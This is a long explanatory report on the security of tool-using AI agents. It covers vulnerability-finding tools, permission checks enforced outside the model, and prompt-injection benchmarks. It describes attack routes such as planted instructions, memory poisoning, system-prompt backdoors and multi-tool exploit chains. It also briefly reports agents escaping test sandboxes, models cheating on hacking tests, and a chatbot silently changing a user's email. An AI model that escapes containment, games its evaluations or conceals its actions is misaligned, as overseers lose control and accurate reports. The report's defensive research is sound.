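AutoGPT was among the affected agents. It had three flaws, two of which had received CVEs by publication. Two of the flaws could let an attacker run code on the server through a text template, and the third allowed forged requests. In the template flaw that Liu and colleagues describe, AutoGPT passed the model's text to software that fills in templates, which also ran any code in the text.

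LangChain was not in the sample, though the researchers used it to build AgentFuzz. Langflow was, and it also had three flaws.

The attacker in this study is a user who sends the agent a malicious request, so the flaws matter most on a server that several people share.

The 34 flaws had received 23 CVEs. One passage in the study gives 27, but the study's list of identifiers contains 23, which matches the abstract. A CVE shows that an authorised organisation accepted the report. It doesn't prove that the developer agreed with the report or fixed the flaw.

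### What AgentFuzz missed

AgentFuzz had no false positives, largely because it reports only vulnerabilities that occur when it runs the agents. Of the 828 calls that its static analysis selected, only 34 (4%) turned out to be vulnerable, which is hardly better than the 3% of LLMSmith's chains that were real.

It is harder to know how many flaws AgentFuzz missed. The researchers read the code for a random sample of 83 calls in which it had found no flaws. Users could not control the data in 78 of them, and a strict check protected another four. The remaining call was vulnerable.

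If that sample is typical, AgentFuzz missed about ten flaws among the nearly 800 calls it cleared, although one case is far too few for a reliable estimate. Liu and colleagues report that AgentFuzz found 97% of the flaws, based on a list of 35 that included 34 found by AgentFuzz. With ten missed flaws, the figure would be about 77%.

The flaw AgentFuzz missed was in Devika, a coding agent. AgentFuzz tests one request at a time, but Devika stored the attacker's text and used it in a dangerous way only after a second message in the same conversation.

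Researchers have since used a similar method to look for requests that make an agent exhaust its server's resources. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* reports 36 flaws that allow this in 16 of 20 agents, with 15 CVEs so far.

### TaintP2X and thousands of projects

A fuzzer can test only software that somebody has installed and started. *TaintP2X*, a study by He, Wang and colleagues for an April 2026 conference, instead analysed code so that it could search thousands of projects. Its tool recognises 97 common ways for a Python program to call a language model, treats each reply as tainted, and traces it to any of 236 sensitive functions. A language model then reviews the paths and discards those where outsiders cannot influence the prompt or where the code checks the reply properly.

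The researchers first tested TaintP2X on 35 known flaws, 14 of them in LangChain's packages. It found 27, while LLMSmith found 17 and AgentFuzz found 7. The comparison understates AgentFuzz's performance because it could not be used on 23 of the flaws, including all those in LangChain. It found 7 of the other 12, including AutoGPT's faulty filter for shell commands, which TaintP2X missed.

He and colleagues then collected 41,266 GitHub projects that used a language model and contained a sensitive function, and scanned the 4,772 that had at least 50 stars. They report 101 paths in 75 projects, and most of the paths led to running code or commands. Their evaluation table instead lists 114 results, 78 real and 36 false, and they do not explain the difference.

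According to the same table, 36% of TaintP2X's 263 results were real before the model's review, and 68% were real afterwards. But the number of real results fell from 95 to 78, so the review seems to have discarded some genuine flaws, even though the researchers count only four as missed.

A real path in the code may still be unimportant. Some were in test or demonstration code, some gave access only to harmless files, and some projects had already documented the risk. The researchers left most of these out of the 40 reports they sent to developers. By publication, developers had confirmed seven and fixed five. The other 33 may also be valid, since some developers may not have replied.

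The researchers also demonstrated an attack for two of the flaws. One was in gpt-engineer, a coding agent that should change files only in its own workspace. It checked the beginning of a file's path before working out where the path led, so the model could write a file outside the workspace. AutoGPT had a similar flaw in 2023, when it did not check the path at all.

### ChainFuzzer and flaws across several tools

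Suppose a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable, but together they let a stranger's web page supply a program that runs on the agent's computer. Testing the last tool alone would not reveal this problem, because the tool is supposed to run files.

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for flaws of this kind. The program starts from a sensitive tool and works backwards to find other tools whose output could reach it, either directly or through something the agent has saved, such as a file or database record. It then gets a local copy of the agent to use those tools in sequence and checks whether test data reaches the sensitive operation.

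Wu and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source projects, including LangChain and AutoGPT, with GPT-5.1 as the model. The projects had 998 tools, 199 of them sensitive. ChainFuzzer proposed 2,388 chains and got the agents to complete 2,213 of them five times in a row. It found 365 flaws in 19 of the 20 projects, and 302 of them (83%) required more than one tool. They give no results for individual projects, so it is unclear how many flaws were in LangChain or AutoGPT, or whether either was the project with no flaws.

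The researchers also checked 200 of the proposed chains by hand and found that in 183, every tool could pass data to the next. Those chains were therefore possible, but the check did not show whether they were dangerous.

GPT-5.1 blocked many of the simplest tests. On a sample of 100 confirmed flaws, the original test data had the intended effect in 18% of trials, and altered versions did in 89%. The 89% rate applies only to flaws that ChainFuzzer had already triggered, so it would probably be lower for an untested chain.

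The total of 365 flaws should be read with caution. They end in at most 199 tools, so many of them share a last step, where one good check could fix several at once. In 225 cases, the dangerous data came from the user, whose request also told the agent which steps to take. An agent that runs a command for its own user may be working as intended, depending on what else is on the server. The other 140 cases are more worrying because the data came from outside content such as web pages, as in the 2023 attack on AutoGPT.

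ChainFuzzer counted a flaw whenever test data influenced an operating-system command, even if this had no harmful effect. Wu and colleagues mention no developer confirmations or CVEs.

### Comparing the counts

The table shows how many of each program's candidates the researchers judged to be real. The figures for LLMSmith come from its test on AgentFuzz's 20 agents.

| Program | Searched | Candidates | Judged real | Share | Response from outside |
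|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | 20 agents | 342 call chains | 10 | 3% | Not applicable |
| AgentFuzz | 20 agents | 828 sensitive calls | 34 | 4% | 23 CVEs |
| TaintP2X | 4,772 projects | 263 paths | 78 | 30% | 7 of 40 reports confirmed |
| ChainFuzzer | 20 projects | 2,388 tool chains | 365 | 15% | None reported |

The shares cannot be compared directly, because a sensitive call is a much looser criterion for a candidate than a complete chain of tools. For the same reason, the increase from 34 flaws to 365 does not mean that agents became ten times less secure in a year.

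The reported rates also depend on which programs each study sampled. AgentFuzz found flaws in 70% of its agents and ChainFuzzer in 95%, while TaintP2X reported unsafe paths in only 1.6% of its projects. The first two studies selected popular programs with many tools, and AgentFuzz was also limited to programs with a web service. TaintP2X scanned any project that used a model and contained a sensitive function, and it misses some flaws. None of these rates applies to companies' private agents, whose code the researchers could not examine.

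Popular projects also attract more people looking for flaws. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* lists 15 security advisories for AutoGPT, the third-highest number in a survey of such projects. The number probably reflects both weak code and close scrutiny.

These programs also detect only certain kinds of flaw. A search for dangerous operations would miss a shop's chatbot retrieving another customer's order, because the chatbot uses a permitted function with an ordinary order number. Sen and Liu adapt taint analysis to leaks between users, which is closer to this problem.

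### Repairs that did not hold

*Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, a 2025 study by Shen, Dai and colleagues, examined what developers did about 221 known flaws in 50 popular agent applications. The researchers collected the flaws from the CVE database, security advisories and reports on GitHub. Three of the four researchers had also worked on AgentFuzz.

Only 52 of the flaws arose because an application passed a model's output to a tool without properly checking it. This was the most common single cause, but most of the flaws could have occurred in software without a language model, and a search for paths from prompt to action would miss many of them.

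Developers acted on 133 flaws within 60 days and on another 26 later. The median time was 11 days, which is fairly quick. They had not acted on the remaining 62. A repair did not always solve the problem, however:

| State of the flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| No longer exploitable | 104 |
| Exploitable only if the user configures the software badly | 12 |
| Still exploitable after an attempted repair | 43 |
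| No repair attempted | 62 |

Most of the 43 failed repairs used incomplete filters. Another 17 relied entirely on warning users or moving the risky code to a package labelled experimental, which leaves the flaw in place.

Flaws in which a model's output reached a tool were especially hard to repair. Of those 52 flaws, 24 (46%) were still exploitable after an attempted repair, compared with 19 of the other 169 (11%).

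LangChain's PALChain solved logic and arithmetic problems by having a model write Python code and then running it. After researchers showed that an attacker could use it to run system commands, LangChain blocked certain imports and functions. Researchers bypassed the block, then did so again after LangChain extended it. A LangChain developer eventually wrote that filters of this kind were "impossible to guarantee". A short list of permitted operations would have been safer but would have limited the problems PALChain could solve. LangChain moved the component to its experimental package.

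Some developers did not regard such flaws as theirs to fix. A LlamaIndex developer argued that "There will ALWAYS be exploits when you have something like text to SQL" and that people who build applications with it must use it safely. A Langflow developer thought even a sandbox would not stop malicious users, and that administrators should not let clients run code. This is reasonable advice for administrators who know about the risk, but Shen and colleagues doubt that most users know enough about security to configure such software properly.

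Developers moved the risky function into an isolated environment for only two of the flaws. Isolation would have suited PALChain, since a calculation does not need access to the rest of the server. But isolation can be expensive when thousands of people use an agent and each needs a separate container. It also does little for an agent that is supposed to change a company's database, because the agent needs access to the records an attacker wants to alter.

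## Enforcing permissions outside the model

A customer-service agent that looks up orders needs access to the order database, so the developer cannot protect the database by isolating the agent from it. Instead, the developer can use ordinary code to check each tool call the model proposes against a set of rules before the framework runs it. Query rewriting does this for SQL, and researchers have since built checks that work for any tool.

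### What a separate check adds

A model with rules in its prompt also processes the conversation, but a check in code receives only a tool's name and arguments. It therefore returns the same result for the same call, however an attacker persuaded the model to make it. To get past the check, the attacker has to find a gap in its rules, because more convincing text won't change the result.

A model that enforces the rules correctly 99% of the time is much weaker than enforcement outside the model, because an attacker can look for the remaining 1%. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares such a model to a processor that usually, but not always, refuses to run data as a program, which would be too unreliable to build a defence on.

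Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, measured the difference on mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, another program for tracking support requests. They work for Redpanda Data, which has a similar check in production. Their check can block a call, narrow a query or remove fields from a result before the model reads it. They tested two Claude models and two GPT-5 models:

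| Share of trials in which | No rules | Six rules in the prompt | The same prompt and an outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| The answer contained an exact protected value | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| A forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| At least one of these happened | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| The agent did the requested job | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |

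The rules in the prompt usually kept protected data out of the models' answers, but the models still fetched it. Having a second model review the answers hardly helped either. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, failures fell only from 61.9% to 58.6%, because the review came after the first model had already received the data or made the change.

Failures would be rarer in ordinary use, because the researchers designed 66 of the 71 tasks so that the check would have to intervene. The agents also did less of what they were asked, which is the main drawback of this approach.

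### Progent and the current customer's orders

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose policies are lists of rules about tool calls. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and can set conditions on the arguments, such as a fixed value or a text pattern. When the model makes a call, Progent checks the forbid rules for that tool first and then the allow rules. If no rule matches, it blocks the call. The agent normally gets an error message explaining why, so it can continue with the rest of its task.

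Suppose customer 5 has logged in to a shop, and its support agent may read that customer's orders but may not change them. In simplified notation, the policy is:

```
forbid get_orders when not (customer_id == 5)
forbid update_order
allow get_orders when customer_id == 5
```

The application takes the number 5 from the login session. If the visitor claims to be customer 6 and the model calls `get_orders` with the number 6 as a result, Progent blocks the call under the first rule. If a delivery note causes the model to try to change an address, the second rule blocks that call. A request for customer 5's own orders goes through.

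The developer has to write these rules by hand, as a fixed policy. Progent can also have a language model write rules from the user's request, but this assumes the user is honest, which is not a safe assumption for a public chatbot. If both sets of rules are used together, the fixed policy must explicitly forbid any call the developer wants to block. When the fixed policy neither allows nor forbids a call, Progent applies the model's rules, which might allow it.

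Progent's rules can only use what is in the call. If the tool took an order number instead of a customer number, Progent would have nothing to compare with the login session, because it does not look up who placed the order. The lookup function itself would have to check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer.

### When a model writes the rules

Fixed rules suit a support agent that has a few tools and does one kind of task. A personal assistant's task changes with every request, so Progent has a model write a policy for each request.

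In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, a workplace chat program, so the agent needs more tools. The model that writes the policy then proposes a broader one.

An attacker could use the same route, for example by planting a request to forward the inbox. Progent therefore compares the old and new policies with a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

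*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A new policy needs approval only if it allows something that the old one blocked, so an attacker who deceives the model still cannot widen the agent's permissions unless somebody agrees.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two collections of simulated tasks with planted attacks. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rate dropped from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. The researchers give no figures for the delay or cost of the extra model calls.

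These results provide little evidence about the solver, because the researchers had Progent approve every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% mainly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. The rate was 2.5% with the first policy and no updates. Rejecting every expansion was the safest automatic setting, and a careful human reviewer reduced the rate to zero.

Progent also reduced successful attacks on models that were already fairly resistant. In AgentDojo, 6.8% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it.

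### SEAgent and the path to a tool

Whether a call is safe can depend on what the agent has just read. Sending an email is usually harmless, but riskier if the agent has just opened a stranger's web page and a private file. Progent's rules do not track which data influenced a call. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) presents SEAgent, which tracks the flow of information between agents and tools.

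SEAgent uses mandatory access control, in which central rules apply to every program and no program can change them. The developer first labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is trustworthy or personal. Agents and document stores also get labels. As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph with an arrow for each exchange of information.

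Each policy has a goal (deny, ask or allow), a path through the graph and a rule about the labels along it. This policy would prevent the support agent from changing anything:

```
Goal deny
Path agent:$A -> tool:$B
Rule B.action=="WRITE"
```

Before each call, SEAgent compares the graph with its policies, starting with the most specific, and applies the first that matches. The policy above blocks `update_order` because of the tool's label, and would also block a new refund tool if the developer labelled it correctly. SEAgent can also match patterns in arguments, so another policy could check the customer number.

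SEAgent allows a call when no policy matches, so a forgotten rule or wrong label can let a harmful call through. Progent blocks unmatched calls, so a forgotten rule only inconveniences users by blocking legitimate calls.

One of the four policies Ji and colleagues tested blocks any path from unchecked outside content to a moderately or highly sensitive tool that writes or executes. This policy might not protect the shop's orders from a planted delivery note, because the note is in the company's own database. A developer could easily label that database as local, even though strangers write some of its contents.

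### What SEAgent costs

SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.14% to zero. On InjecAgent, another collection of attacks, it reduced the rate to zero from between 7% and 80%, depending on the attack. A language model had labelled the tools, and people had corrected the labels.

Ji and colleagues measured lost performance on a different collection, API-Bank, which contains no attacks:

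| Tools needed | Correct calls, unprotected | Correct calls, SEAgent | Tasks wrongly flagged | Time, unprotected | Time, SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.33% | 74.73% | 0% | 10.80 s | 9.00 s |
| Two | 79.27% | 71.34% | 0% | 10.43 s | 11.16 s |
| Three or more | 63.43% | 67.91% | 5.13% | 15.54 s | 12.79 s |

The differences go in both directions, so SEAgent seems to do little harm to performance here. But these runs left out its memory module, which a real conversation would need. SEAgent clears the agent's context after each request, and a separate model decides which earlier material to bring back. In a second test with this module, correct calls on two-tool tasks fell from 74.39% to 50.00%, and the time rose from 1.83 to 5.62 seconds. The researchers see no noticeable loss of usability because the average over all tasks fell only from 72.97% to 68.29%, but the loss would be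 serious for an agent that usually needs two tools.

The delay comes from the memory module, since comparing the graph with the policies took only three to six milliseconds. That measurement comes from tests with several cooperating agents. The researchers did not enforce the policies in those tests, so the good task results are not evidence about mistaken denials. The only evidence that SEAgent stops one agent from misusing another is a single worked example, in which a web-browsing agent asks a smart-lock agent to open the front door.

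### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which gives each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a list of the people who may read it. Anything the agent produces from several pieces inherits their restrictions. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

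Before an agent takes an action with consequences, FIDES checks that only trusted data influenced the decision. Before the agent sends data out, FIDES can also check that every recipient is allowed to read it. If the shop later let its support agent change delivery addresses, these rules would allow the agent to do so at the customer's request, but not once its model had read an untrusted delivery note.

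This would stop much ordinary work, so FIDES adapts Willison's dual-model design. It can store the note in a variable, show the main model only the variable's name, and have a second model that has no tools answer a yes-or-no question about the note. An attacker might still cause a wrong answer, but a yes or no cannot carry new instructions.

With the policies switched on, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent without them. The researchers had marked as untrusted every field that an attack in the collection used, so they knew in advance where the attacks would be. This is the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when there were no attacks:

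| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same policies. It completed far fewer than an unprotected agent. Some of this loss is intentional, because many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policies are meant to prevent. The rest is partly due to GPT-4o's trouble with variables. OpenAI's o1 completed 68% of the travel tasks with FIDES, and newer models would probably do better still.

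The same caution applies to SEAgent's zero on this collection, because Ji and colleagues do not report how many genuine AgentDojo tasks their policies blocked. A ban on sensitive actions after the agent reads outside content could well block some.

### Separate applications and narrower credentials

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) keeps applications apart, much as a phone does. Each application has its own model and cannot see the others' data. A central hub passes requests between them with the user's permission. The paper reports no loss of functionality on LangChain's own test tasks and a slowdown of less than 30% for about three-quarters of requests.

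Ji and colleagues got much worse results for IsolateGPT on API-Bank. On two-tool tasks, it made 37% of calls correctly, compared with 79% for an unprotected agent, and took more than three times as long. They were comparing it with their own system, but they also found a weakness in IsolateGPT's design. Its hub relies on a model too, and when they planted text in a document store that the hub read, 43% to 55% of the attacks succeeded.

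Isolation makes sense if the order lookup and the email tool come from different companies that do not trust each other. It does little to protect the shop if a single application can both read and change orders, because the dangerous call stays inside that application.

Another option is to narrow the credential. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) stress in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an agent can hold a valid credential and still have no authority for a particular action. For the support agent, the shop could issue a token that can only read customer 5's orders and expires when the chat ends. The order service would then refuse any other request, even if an attacker bypassed the check at the tool. Existing standards can express such limits, but Millstone and colleagues point out that the service issuing the token must know the task, and every system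 that receives the token must be able to enforce its limits.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes creating a new agent for each task, giving it only the data it needs and discarding it afterwards. An attacker who takes control of one agent then cannot influence the next.

### What LangChain offers

LangChain leaves most of these decisions to the developer. An agent made with `create_agent` can call only the tools the developer gives it, so the simplest way to protect the shop's orders is to leave out `update_order`. Developers can also add middleware, code that runs around the steps of the loop and can refuse a tool call.

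LangChain 1.0 includes middleware for approvals. The developer lists the tools that need approval, and LangChain pauses whenever the model calls one of them. A person can then approve the call, edit its arguments or reject it. Tools are listed by name, so the developer can require approval for every refund, but the list alone does not distinguish small refunds from large ones.

Shi and colleagues have packaged Progent as LangChain middleware, which lets developers apply rules to tool-call arguments without changing the agent's code. Progent reduced the attack success rate on a LangChain agent to about 1%.

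### Who writes the policy

The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can request suitable permissions, but an agent may get its task in one sentence. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a program for managing software projects, and say that the work is done. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions should change, but by then the agent's context may contain text from strangers.

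A policy written by a model may be wrong from the start. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that malicious tool results might lead Progent to loosen those rules. Progent's approval step addresses the second objection if the person approving is careful. The first objection remains, because the solver can show that a new policy is no broader than the old one but cannot show that the old one was right.

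Ji and colleagues use a few general policies instead of writing one for every task, which shifts much of the work to labelling the tools. Millstone and colleagues let the data owner limit what any agent may do, and an agent's developer can only tighten those limits. In the shop, the team that runs the order database could forbid changes, and a support agent's developer could not accidentally override that rule. Automatic checks can find contradictory rules, but someone still has to decide what the organisation wants.

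Removing a sensitive field from a result also requires knowing which fields the tool returns. In a 2026 survey cited by Millstone and colleagues, only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers declared these fields.

Many developers write security rules for their agents but don't enforce them outside the model. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which 84% to 96% of the security rules in agents' instruction files had no matching control in the software around the model. These developers had already decided what the agent may do, which is the hard part.

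### Mistaken denials

SEAgent wrongly flagged two tasks in the API-Bank test. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the false alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the label would also cover any instructions an attacker planted there.

Completed work fell from 79.1% to 60.9% in Millstone and colleagues' test, but this overstates the loss because the researchers counted correctly blocked tasks as unfinished. The policy was supposed to deny the request or hold it for approval in 12 of the 71 tasks. When the check only had to narrow a query or hide some data, the agents finished 71.7% of the tasks. They finished 90.0% when it did not have to intervene, but this covers only five tasks. The share of trials in which the agent did permitted work without a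 leak or forbidden change rose from 22.0% to 58.9%.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparison between protected and unprotected agents is unfair. Researchers run the protected agent without human help and count every blocked call against it, but they let the unprotected agent act without restriction. In practice, a company would require human approval for the unprotected agent's important actions. Even a basic version of FIDES's labels reduced approvals by up to a third on AgentDojo without reducing the number of completed tasks.

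This is a good argument for an office assistant with a user present, but a weaker one for a public chatbot, which may have nobody available to approve a blocked call.

### Permitted calls that still do harm

An attacker can sometimes cause harm through a call that the agent is supposed to make. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this on CaMeL, a system that fixes the order of tool calls before the agent reads any untrusted text. A homeowner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had inserted text in the message that supplied a different ID. The agent made exactly the calls it had planned and gave the attacker access.

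FIDES could require the ID to come from a trusted source, which would block both the attack and the homeowner's genuine request. Progent could allow access only for IDs on a list, if the homeowner had made one. Without such a list, no rule can identify the daughter's ID, so the agent would have to ask the homeowner.

Permitted queries can also reveal hidden data. In Millstone and colleagues' test, one agent filtered records by an email field it was not allowed to see and learned about the addresses from the number of matches. In four other trials, an agent worked out an exact address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. Less precise counts or a limit on queries might prevent the first kind of leak, but the researchers did not test either.

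Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product. A rule about tool calls cannot stop these attacks, because the agent is supposed to choose and buy a product.

### Approval fatigue

People who get too many approval requests stop reading them. Shi and colleagues reply that Progent rarely asks for approval, since only 6% of its policy updates on AgentDojo needed it. Because that figure is a share of updates rather than tasks, a long task could still involve several requests. In reporting a zero attack rate with human approval, they also assume that the approver has strong security awareness and would never give an agent unrestricted use of a tool that sends money.

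Kolluri and colleagues try to reduce the number of approvals an agent needs. Their agent, Prudentia, is built on FIDES and can plan to avoid calls that its policies will block. It can also ask the user to approve a piece of data once, such as an email listing ten jobs, instead of approving ten separate calls. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. The researchers counted the requests and assumed that a person would accept them, so they did not test whether people read requests more carefully when there are fewer of them.

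Approving a whole email is also riskier, because a user who overlooks an instruction planted in it permits every action that follows. SEAgent has a similar weakness when a policy's goal is to ask, because the user can choose to allow the same pattern permanently. This saves the user from further requests, but one careless click creates a lasting exception.

Millstone and colleagues recommend revising the policy when approval requests rise. Rules should allow harmless calls that people approve every day and forbid calls they would never approve, such as the support agent's changes to orders, so that nobody has to be asked.

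## What tests on isolated copies can and cannot show

Millstone and colleagues tested their permission check on mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow. Most research on agent security uses copies like these, because an attack on a live service could expose real people's data and is usually illegal without the owner's consent. A copy protects the public only if the agent inside it cannot reach real systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each disclosed tests in which agents had done so.

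### Building a test instance

To test the job marketplace's chatbot, a researcher can install it in a container or virtual machine and fill its database with invented people, so that a successful attack doesn't reveal a real person's phone number. The researcher gives the chatbot a database password that works only on this copy, and discards the password after the test. An agent may use any key it finds, so it should not have access to real ones.

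The copy should also have no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards. The rules allow only one outgoing connection by default, to the model's own API, and testers must keep the API keys outside the test environment. AutoGPT's self-built container would have broken the rule on keys in 2023, because it held both the key and the code that the model wrote. Testers must also verify the configuration before every evaluation, because one wrong setting can give the agent access to the whole internet.

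Anthropic wants testers to let the model try to escape its sandbox before the real test. The testers would do this without internet access, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and they would tell the model to stop and report if it gets out.

The researcher should record the exact versions of the model, framework and database, as Pedro and colleagues did. Otherwise, someone who repeats the test a year later and gets a different result cannot tell which component caused the change.

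Researchers should keep logs where the agent cannot write to them, preferably on another machine, and use them to decide whether an attack succeeded. The agent's own account is not enough. The job marketplace's chatbot, for example, changed a victim's email address without mentioning it. A few lines of code that compare the users table before and after the run would reliably detect such a change.

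A check that doesn't rely on the agent's account can still measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret text called a flag. OpenAI's code checked the flag but not how the model had obtained it, so a model that found the answer elsewhere would also have passed. This is a common problem. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its tests of models' hacking ability.

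### Built, installed or simulated

Researchers who build their own target, as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian did with TicketOracle, can change one part at a time and see what difference it makes. Their results show what happens when a developer gives a chatbot an unrestricted tool, but not how many developers do so, because the researchers put the weakness there themselves.

A local installation of real software avoids this problem. When Positive Security broke out of AutoGPT's container, it found a fault in files that users had downloaded. But an installation on a researcher's computer normally lacks whatever a company has added around the software, such as a firewall or a database account with fewer permissions, and it may also lack the company's mistakes.

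Other tests have no real software behind the tools. A program supplies an invented inbox or bank account, returns a plausible result for each tool call and records what the model does. These tests are safe and cost little, so they can be run thousands of times on many models. They measure the model's choices well, but they cannot reveal a faulty path check or a writable settings file because they don't run the software that would contain these flaws. A standard set of such tasks with scoring rules is called a benchmark.

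### InjecAgent, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench

InjecAgent, from 2024, has the simplest design of the three main benchmarks. The model receives a user's request and a tool result containing a planted instruction, and the benchmark's code checks whether the model calls the tool the attacker wants. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian credit it with showing that indirect injection can redirect an agent to tools its user never intended it to use. In a real attack, the agent would have to come across the planted text by itself, but here the researchers supply it in the tool result.

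AgentDojo, also from 2024, has agents carry out whole tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and Slack workspace. The agents' tools change the simulated data, and ordinary code checks the data at the end to determine whether the attacker reached their goal and whether the user's task got done. Researchers could therefore use AgentDojo to measure how much of the user's work FIDES prevented.

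Meta tested two prompt-injection filters on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, and together they cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%. VentureBeat points out that this tests the filters on a public benchmark, not a model in the kind of product a company would use. Developers can also see a public benchmark's attacks beforehand, so their defences may fit those attacks better than new ones.

Both of these benchmarks cover only indirect prompt injection. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also tests direct injection, poisoned memory and a backdoor. To poison the memory, the attacker plants false plans in the store of past solutions that the agent consults. The backdoor is a hidden instruction in the system prompt that takes effect only under certain conditions. The benchmark includes ten agents for ten settings, among them finance, online shopping and self-driving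 cars, with 400 tasks and more than 400 tools.

The highest average attack success rate in ASB was 84.30%. The 13 models tested are now old, so this number is of historical interest only. It also depends on generous assumptions about the attacker's access. In ASB's version of prompt injection, the attacker plants text and adds their own tools to the agent's list, and an attack succeeds if the agent uses all of those tools. For the backdoor, the attacker writes part of the system prompt, perhaps by posing as an expert the developer has hired. A visitor to the job marketplace can't add tools or write any of the system prompt. ASB's rates are more relevant to a developer who imports tools from strangers, as in the study by Li and colleagues.

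### Scores for models from 2026

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 scenarios where it controlled a web browser. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8. In September 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

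These scores cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's 3% to 4% for GPT-5.6, because the companies used different attacks and different ways of counting. The browser result also comes from Anthropic's own software, so a developer who connects the same model to LangChain may not have all the protections that Anthropic built into its browser agent.

### Zero successes in ten trials

In TicketOracle, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in all ten trials. If an attack has a probability *p* of working in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − *p*)^10. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with ten failures, set this chance to 5%:

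(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.259

An attack that really works 26% of the time would therefore still score zero in one such test out of 20. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence. (Some statisticians prefer a two-sided interval, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and raises the limit to 31%.) More trials lower the limit, though slowly:

| Independent trials without a success | Highest true rate at 95% confidence |
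|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The row for 129 trials corresponds to Opus 5's browser test, if each scenario counts as one trial. Zero successes in that test is much stronger evidence than zero in TicketOracle's, but it would not rule out a success rate of one in 50. Naik and colleagues' attack on o4-mini worked about once in 250 questions. A tester would need 748 trials without a success to rule out a rate that low.

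The same reasoning applies when an attack succeeds in every trial. Pedro and colleagues ran each SQL attack 20 times, so a 100% success rate in their table is compatible with a true rate as low as 86%. The difference matters little in practice because an attacker can try again.

The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent, but TicketOracle's ten trials took place in a single conversation. In the extreme case, the model refuses once and then repeats that refusal nine times, so the ten trials provide no more evidence than one. One failed attack is compatible with a true success rate of up to 95%.

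Testing an isolated copy also assumes that the tester's attacks are a fair sample of the attacks the model will meet. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes this point about tests of ability, where a score supports predictions only about tasks drawn from the same set. A real attacker looks for a text that works rather than drawing texts at random.

### Attackers who keep trying

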